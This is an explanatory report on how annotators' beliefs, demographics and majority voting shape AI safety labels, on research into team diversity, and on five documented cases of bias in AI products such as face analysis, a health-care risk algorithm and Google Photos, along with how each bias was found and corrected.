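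Beliefs therefore predicted the ratings far better than sex or race did. Part of the strongest link is close to circular, though, because the scale for racist beliefs measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and some of the posts express the same opinions. People who agreed with those posts were unlikely to take offence. The finding still matters to a company that hires annotators, because people with these beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. For the anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched these annotators' ratings better than those of other annotators.

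*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared identities on a much larger scale. Three pools of American annotators, one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool that was neither, rated the same 25,500 news comments. On average, their ratings hardly differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 1.04 times the control pool's, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The largest gap was in ratings of threats, where the African American pool's odds were 1.4 times the control pool's.

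Some disagreements cancel out in these averages. On about 12 per cent of comments, the average rating from each minority pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point in either direction on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71 per cent mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Each pool supplied only five ratings per comment, so two pools with the same background would also sometimes differ by a point. The vendor that recruited the annotators had also picked those who scored best on a screening test, which may have removed some people with unusual views.

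Annotators from a targeted group sometimes see less harm in posts about their group than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, and half of the ratings came from members of the group in question. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5 per cent of the posts, and in most of these cases the outsiders called the post toxic. For posts about Asian people, though, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. A company that recruited more Black or LGBTQ annotators might therefore hide fewer posts about those groups, including posts by their members.

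Ratings of images give similar results. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people for *Whose View of Safety?*, spread evenly over 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman had a 55 per cent chance of finding an image more harmful to herself than the man found it to himself, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. In a pair of one Black and one white rater, the Black rater had a 57 per cent chance of finding the image more harmful.

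Rastogi and colleagues then simulated an ordinary safety check with five raters. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed, or about 6 per cent of the 450 images in the bias category. The share would be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

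### How majority voting erases a minority's judgement

Suppose ten annotators, two of them deaf, label 1,000 comments, and the majority vote decides each label. Thirty of the comments contain an insult that only deaf people recognise. The vote on each of those is eight to two, so the dataset records all 30 as harmless. If everyone agrees about the other 970, 99.4 per cent of the individual labels match the majority's. A standard quality check would rate this dataset as excellent, but a model trained on it would learn to treat the insult as harmless.

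A real example comes from DICES, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. In one of them, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36 per cent of the 25 white raters and 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters judged this conversation unsafe. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item. If a company drew five at random from these two groups, the label would depend heavily on the mix:

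| Black raters on a panel of five | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 84% |

Adding one Black rater to a white panel raises the chance by only 11 percentage points. Voting also widens the gap between the groups, from 34 points between individuals to 59 points between an all-white and an all-Black panel.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and with so few raters the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. Across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither race nor sex had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to rate a conversation unsafe.

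A large and varied panel can also be more lenient than an expert. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations, each judged by the same 104 raters of varied age, sex and ethnicity. An in-house safety expert disagreed with the majority of raters by calling 30 per cent of the conversations unsafe and 4 per cent safe. The expert may have applied stricter rules, but a company that replaced its expert with a majority vote of this diverse crowd would have flagged far fewer conversations as unsafe.

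Majority voting represents annotators' opinions better when the answer is obvious. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) reports that majority labels captured annotators' opinions well where the sexism in a post was clear. For less obvious judgements, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that in most of eight labelling tasks the majority label under-represented or ignored the views of many annotators.

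### How little demographic attributes predict

Annotators' demographic attributes usually explain very little of the disagreement between them. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined disagreement about the same text in three datasets, including DICES. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 per cent of it, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7 per cent. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), annotators' backgrounds and attitudes together explained less than 10 per cent of the disagreement in many language tasks.

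Predictions about individuals fail for the same reason. For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering five subjects, including offensiveness, politeness and safety. Adding an annotator's age, sex, race and education to the model's input barely improved its predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. For people whose labels were in the training data, adding an identification number improved predictions much more than adding those four facts did. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier study of toxic comments, also found no significant gain from demographic attributes. Its title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

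A text's content often affects its label more than the annotator's identity does. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of the variation in sexism labels on tweets to differences between the tweets. Female and male annotators did not label the tweets significantly differently, but labels did differ by annotators' ethnicity.

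The effect of an annotator's characteristics can also depend on the text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, accounting for some people's tendency to rate everything higher. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but in one of those two, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. They also split the annotators of another dataset into two random halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. A company that recruits a second panel with similar demographics to the first can therefore expect some of the patterns in its labels to change.

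These findings are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 40 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women find a certain post offensive. Sex then accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation, because both groups are so divided. Yet if 1,000 men and 1,000 women rated the post, the 10-point gap would be obvious, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

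individual rating = typical rating of the text + shift shared by the group + personal remainder

As with averaged predictions, independent personal differences largely cancel out in a big group, while the shared shift stays the same size. In the experiments, demographic information did little to improve predictions about individuals but improved estimates of a whole population's opinions.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for choosing a few colleagues by demographic group. A development team may have only six or ten members, so few that personal differences easily outweigh a group's average tendency. Knowing that a new hire is a woman tells a manager little about how she will judge a particular post. However, this evidence is about judgements of offensiveness, and demographic background may be a better predictor of who notices that a product fails for people like themselves.

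### Choosing annotators and keeping their disagreements

A panel that mirrors the population is a poor choice if the text concerns a small group. A company that labels posts about Muslims needs enough Muslim annotators to show how much they differ among themselves. That may mean dozens, and finding them can be slow and expensive. The company could also select people by their beliefs, which predict ratings better, but it would have to decide which beliefs qualify. Excluding all conservatives, for example, would build in a different bias. Even a homogeneous group of engineers can hire a varied panel by either method.

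The company can also keep all ten labels for each comment in the earlier example instead of combining them into one. The 30 insults then score 20 per cent instead of zero, and the company can send any comment with such a score to a human reviewer. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes training a model to predict each annotator's label separately. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, describes a related method called jury learning, which lets a developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and see how it would judge a post.

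In one experiment, how disagreement was handled made a bigger difference than who the annotators were. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers about gender, then trained seven language models on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. But voting also combined 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers, leaving about a third as many training examples, which could explain part of the gain.

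The experiment also does not support the idea that a minority's ratings always produce a better model. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness than white participants had.

Some disagreement between annotators is error, so keeping all of it preserves mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous instructions, and by different values. An annotator who judges the user's question when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply needs better training. Ambiguous instructions need rewriting. Only a difference in values requires the company to decide whose view should count.

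*Dealing with Disagreements* warns of two risks in modelling individual annotators. The models can expose people's private opinions, and developers could marginalise minorities even more than voting does if they give less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority.

### Diversity and performance in working teams

Research on working teams mostly measures how well they perform, not whether their products are fair. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in this case from many disciplines and countries. Earlier meta-analyses had found only weak average effects, but many of them had mixed situations where diversity should help with those where it might hurt. According to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*, the new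 results contradict both the claim that diversity always improves performance and the claim that it is inherently harmful.

A weak correlation makes little difference to any one team. If diversity and performance had a correlation of 0.1, a team with above-average diversity would have about a 53 per cent chance of above-average performance. The press reports much stronger figures, but some are based on a different comparison. Persuasion cites a study in which diverse teams made better decisions than individuals 87 per cent of the time. The study did not compare diverse teams with homogeneous ones.

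Opposing effects may explain the weak average. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams to test the idea that demographic diversity makes people share and examine more information but also leads them to divide their colleagues into "us" and "them". They found more of this division in more diverse teams. That matches the friction in some formal models of diverse groups, though a little friction can help in those models.

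Even a strong correlation could reflect companies' wealth rather than their teams' diversity. Suppose 100 mixed and 100 homogeneous teams each build a hiring model, and team composition has no effect. Rich companies employ 80 of the mixed teams and 20 of the homogeneous ones. They can afford careful testing, so their models have an average gap of 4 percentage points between men and women, compared with 10 points at poorer companies. The average gap would then be 5.2 points for the mixed teams' models and 8.8 points for the homogeneous teams' models. Anyone who ignored the companies' wealth would attribute the whole difference to diversity.

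### The missing study of teams and fairness

No published study seems to compare real development teams and measure how fair their products are. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure the fairness of what their four teams built. Magalhães and colleagues, who used student pairs, plan to study gender next, then ethnicity, then combinations of characteristics.

The data for comparing working teams is hard to get. Companies know who worked on each product and may know how it treats different groups, but they have little reason to publish both. An engineer's ethnicity or disability is also sensitive, and in a team of six, colleagues could easily work out whom a published figure described. People also join and leave during a project, so a researcher would have to decide whom to count as a team member.

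Fairness is also hard to compare across products, because an error gap in a face-recognition system is not equivalent to an approval gap in a loan model. A study would need about 780 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, even if richer companies did not distort the comparison.

An experiment could avoid several of these problems by randomly assigning experienced practitioners to teams, giving every team the same biased dataset and several weeks to work on it, and testing the finished models on data the teams had never seen. The shared task would make the results comparable. The main obstacle would be paying hundreds of teams for weeks of skilled work.

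## Documented cases of who found the bias and how it was corrected

Surveys and short experiments rarely follow a bias from the person who noticed it to whatever the company did next. Five published cases do.

| Case | Who noticed | Likely fault in the data | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis services, 2017 | Two researchers outside the product teams | Too few dark-skinned women | New versions cut the gap between groups by 51 to 93 per cent |
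| US health-care algorithm, 2019 | Outside researchers | Cost of care stood in for need | In a test, retraining on health and cost cut the bias by 84 per cent |
| Amazon's hiring tool, 2015 | The company itself | Past applications came mostly from men | Amazon edited the tool, then shut it down |
| Google Photos, 2015 | A Black user | Too few photos of Black people | Google blocked the label |
| OpenAI's image generator, 2022 | The company itself | A filter removed more pictures of women than of men | Weights undid most of the filter's effect |

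The public accounts don't give the sex or ethnicity of the people who built any of these products, so the cases can show who noticed a bias but not whether a different team would have noticed it sooner.

### Face analysis, tested twice

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold in 2017 for classifying faces as male or female. No service misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate ranged from 20.8 per cent for Microsoft to 34.7 per cent for IBM.

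Existing tests could easily miss this. In IJB-A, a US government test set meant to be geographically diverse, 22 of the 500 people (4.4 per cent) were darker-skinned women. A program that got a third of them wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. An earlier government study had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

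Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women were 21 per cent of the set but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were more consistent, and got much the same result. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so a shortage of dark-skinned women in it is the likely but unproven cause.

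Both researchers are Black women, which fits the idea that people look for failures that affect people like themselves. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so one of the three companies employed someone who could find the fault, though apparently in a different part of the business.

The researchers sent the companies their results without company names in December 2017, then published them with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and added two companies.

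| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

*Difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points.*

Overall error at the three original companies also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement in fairness did not reduce accuracy. IBM and Microsoft publicly cited more varied training data. In experiments, that remedy has worked better for images than for tabular data. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may also have been improving.

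Seven months is too short for hiring to have changed the three teams much. Largely the same people probably made the correction, so they were already able to reduce the bias but had lacked knowledge of it or a reason to act on it. This is evidence against the obstacles claim for this product, at least for companies with this much money.

Kairos complicates the claim that team composition makes a difference. Its founder responded publicly to the first study and said that the issue resonated with him as a "minority founder", but his company's service still misclassified 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. His concern had not yet produced a fair product, though this case involves one founder rather than a whole team.

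The improvements did not necessarily extend to other tasks. For a later set of celebrity photographs, *Saving Face* (2020) reports gaps of 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, both publicly audited by then, but 19.1 points at another company, Clarifai. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may correct only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the different task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

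In June 2020, after protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. It had halved the gap two years earlier. Amazon suspended police use of its service for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law governing it.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Among patients it gave the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

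The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the programme used this as a measure of need. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that, of two equally ill patients, the one with better access to doctors will cost $10,000 a year and the other $8,000. A programme that admits only patients predicted to cost more than $9,000 will exclude the second, but a test of the algorithm's accuracy would not reveal the bias.

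This is label bias, even if every figure in the cost column is right. The designers had practical reasons for using cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. A team short of time could easily make the same choice.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If a programme had 1,000 places and could not expand, 288 of them would go to Black patients instead of less ill patients of other races.

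The researchers also retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to the trade publication HealthExec. They set up an unpaid collaboration to improve it further. The 84 per cent figure comes from a test. The face-analysis companies went through a second audit, but no later study seems to have measured how this algorithm performs in hospitals after the change.

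Exposing this bias meant comparing risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which required medical knowledge and records of both health and race. A patient could not have noticed it from personal experience, because patients don't see the scores of others who are equally ill. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect team composition to matter most when a team chooses what to predict, and a doctor or patient on the original team might have asked whether cost was the right choice. But nobody has published who chose cost or whether anyone objected.

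### Amazon's hiring tool

West and colleagues used this case to connect biased workplaces with biased products. The original report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, Reuters, 2018), supports a more complicated account. It relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Amazon set up the team in Edinburgh, where it grew to about a dozen people. They built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally.

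Editing the models to ignore terms such as "women's" dealt with only the most obvious signals. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". If a team neutralised 100 of the 50,000 terms, a model could still learn to prefer men from the other 49,900.

Gender bias was only one reason the project failed, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Because of other problems with the data, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. A fair version might have been just as useless, so the case is weaker evidence that bias is impossible to correct than many retellings imply.

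Dastin doesn't report who first noticed the bias, so it could have been a woman on the team or an all-male team making a routine comparison. Amazon did not publish how many women worked in its technical roles or on this team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

At the time of the report, Amazon still used a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One source said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

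### The label Google removed

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old Black web developer, saw that Google's new photo app had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorilla" when it sorted his pictures by subject. He complained on Twitter, and Google resolved the problem within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

The quick remedy was to stop the app from using the word. More than two years later, Wired tested the app on 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words.

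*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (New York Times, 2023) tested Google Photos on 44 images, and the app could not find gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Google had apparently blocked more primate labels than before. Apple's app had the same gap. Google said that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after its app had labeled Black people as gorillas and later co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people seldom need to search for gorillas and the insult of being mislabeled as one is serious.

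The block prevents that insult. Google says it has consulted experts and diversified its images, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the underlying model has improved. The block has not prevented other mistakes. In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found that a Google service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun", as it recalls in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

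Google still seems to block words. In August 2026 a user complained that Google Photos would not search personal pictures for "cannabis" or "weed", although "hemp" brought them up (Android Authority, *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures*, 2026). Although unrelated to race, this case illustrates that blocking a word does little to change what the software can recognise.

Two former employees told the New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people, and had missed the problem because it asked too few employees to try the app before release. The second explanation partly supports the claim that team composition matters, since Black employees' own photos were the most likely to reveal the fault. But the number of testers matters too. If the fault appeared in the photo collection of one Black person in 1,000, ten Black testers would have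 a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance. A development team of ordinary size could easily miss the fault, whatever its composition.

Google later caught a similar fault itself. During internal testing, its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed the problem before releasing the product. The public knows about it only because a former Google worker told a reporter.

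### Generative AI

A filter OpenAI used made its image generator more biased towards men. This is one of the few cases of bias in generative AI with a public account of both the fault and the correction. Here too, people inside the company noticed the bias, but they did so by comparing results before and after filtering, a method that doesn't depend on anyone's background.

No case from 2025 or 2026 seems to have such a complete record, from discovery to a measured correction. One reason may be that a single output seldom proves bias. Alciné needed only one label to show that Google's app was at fault, but suppose an image generator draws a man nine times in ten when asked for a chief executive. A user who asks for four pictures will get four men 66 per cent of the time. An unbiased generator would also produce four men 6 per cent of the time, so this user has grounds for suspicion but no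 proof. A hundred users who pooled their 400 pictures could be almost certain of the bias.

Researchers have started to organise users in this way. *WeAudit* (2025) is about helping users and practitioners audit generative AI together, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) applies crowd auditing to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A crowd can include far more kinds of people than a development team, but it can't retrain the model, so a finding still has to reach somebody at the company with the authority to act on it.

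### Why outsiders appear so often

Outsiders found the bias in three of the five cases, and in two of those three the people who noticed belonged to the affected group. The way cases become public makes it unsafe to conclude from these counts that insiders rarely notice bias, or that teams without Black members fail to notice racial bias.

Suppose that companies build 100 biased products. Their own staff notice and correct the bias in 80, and four of these cases reach the press. Outsiders discover the bias in ten of the other 20 and publish all ten. The public then knows of 14 cases, 71 per cent of which outsiders found, although staff noticed 80 per cent of all the biases.

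The real proportions are unknown, but anonymous sources revealed both the Amazon and Nest cases, and Amazon had noticed its bias about three years earlier. Companies have little to gain from announcing a fault that no customer has seen. A team that catches many biases before release, whether mixed or homogeneous, will therefore leave almost no public record of doing so. If mixed teams are better at this, the public cases will under-represent their successes.

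The cases are stronger evidence for a narrower point, that personal experience helps most with faults a person can see in a single result. Alciné recognised at once what the label meant and needed no statistical training to do so. The people harmed by the health-care bias could not see it, and only researchers with the right records could find it. Similarly, participants in the Penn State experiments noticed bad results more readily than bad data.

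### Audits and paid reports as substitutes

An outside audit can supply knowledge that a team lacks without changing the team, and the face-analysis audits are the best evidence of this. Buolamwini and Gebru named three competitors at once, and *The New York Times* covered the results, so each company risked looking worse than its rivals if it did nothing. An engineer at one of those companies who had measured the same gap in 2017 would not have had that public pressure to support the finding.

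Independent testing also mattered. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only predictions with a confidence score above 99 per cent, which left out many of the faces that were hard to classify.

However, audits depend on access. Anyone could sign up as a developer and send pictures to the face-analysis services. The health-care audit needed confidential medical records, and no outsider could have tested Amazon's tool because the company never released it. Auditors may also break a website's terms of use. Dastin noted that in 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a US law that allowed the prosecution of researchers who test hiring sites for discrimination.

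Outside audits also tend to come late. By the time outsiders can test a product, it may already have harmed people, whereas a colleague or tester can object before release, as happened with the Nest camera. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini point out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that audits are increasingly popular but remain poorly defined. A company could therefore call a brief check by a friendly consultant an audit.

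Public pressure can also lead to careless corrections. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied set of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. In 2019 contractors collecting face scans for Google, which wanted more dark-skinned people in its data, reportedly targeted homeless people. Google's executives called this "very disturbing". Both companies rushed to fill a gap in their data and gave too little thought to the people whose faces they used. A more diverse team might have objected, but the accounts don't show whether anyone did.

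Software companies already pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, has published a report on how to adapt the idea to harm caused by algorithms. A bounty would reach people a company would never think of hiring and pay them for what they notice. By contrast, Obermeyer and colleagues worked on improving the health-care algorithm without pay.

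Bounties are much better suited to biases that users can see. A user can photograph an offensive label and send it in, but no patient could have reported that an algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. The company also decides which reports to pay for, so a finder may earn nothing for reporting a bias the company considers harmless. There is no evidence for bounties comparable to the second face-analysis audit, which measured the same products before and after outsiders reported the problem.

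The question of team composition remains with either substitute, because who audits a product affects what the audit looks for. The government researchers who tested gender classification without including any African or Caribbean countries were also outsiders. A company that relies on outside help still has to choose people who will test the product on the groups it is most likely to fail.
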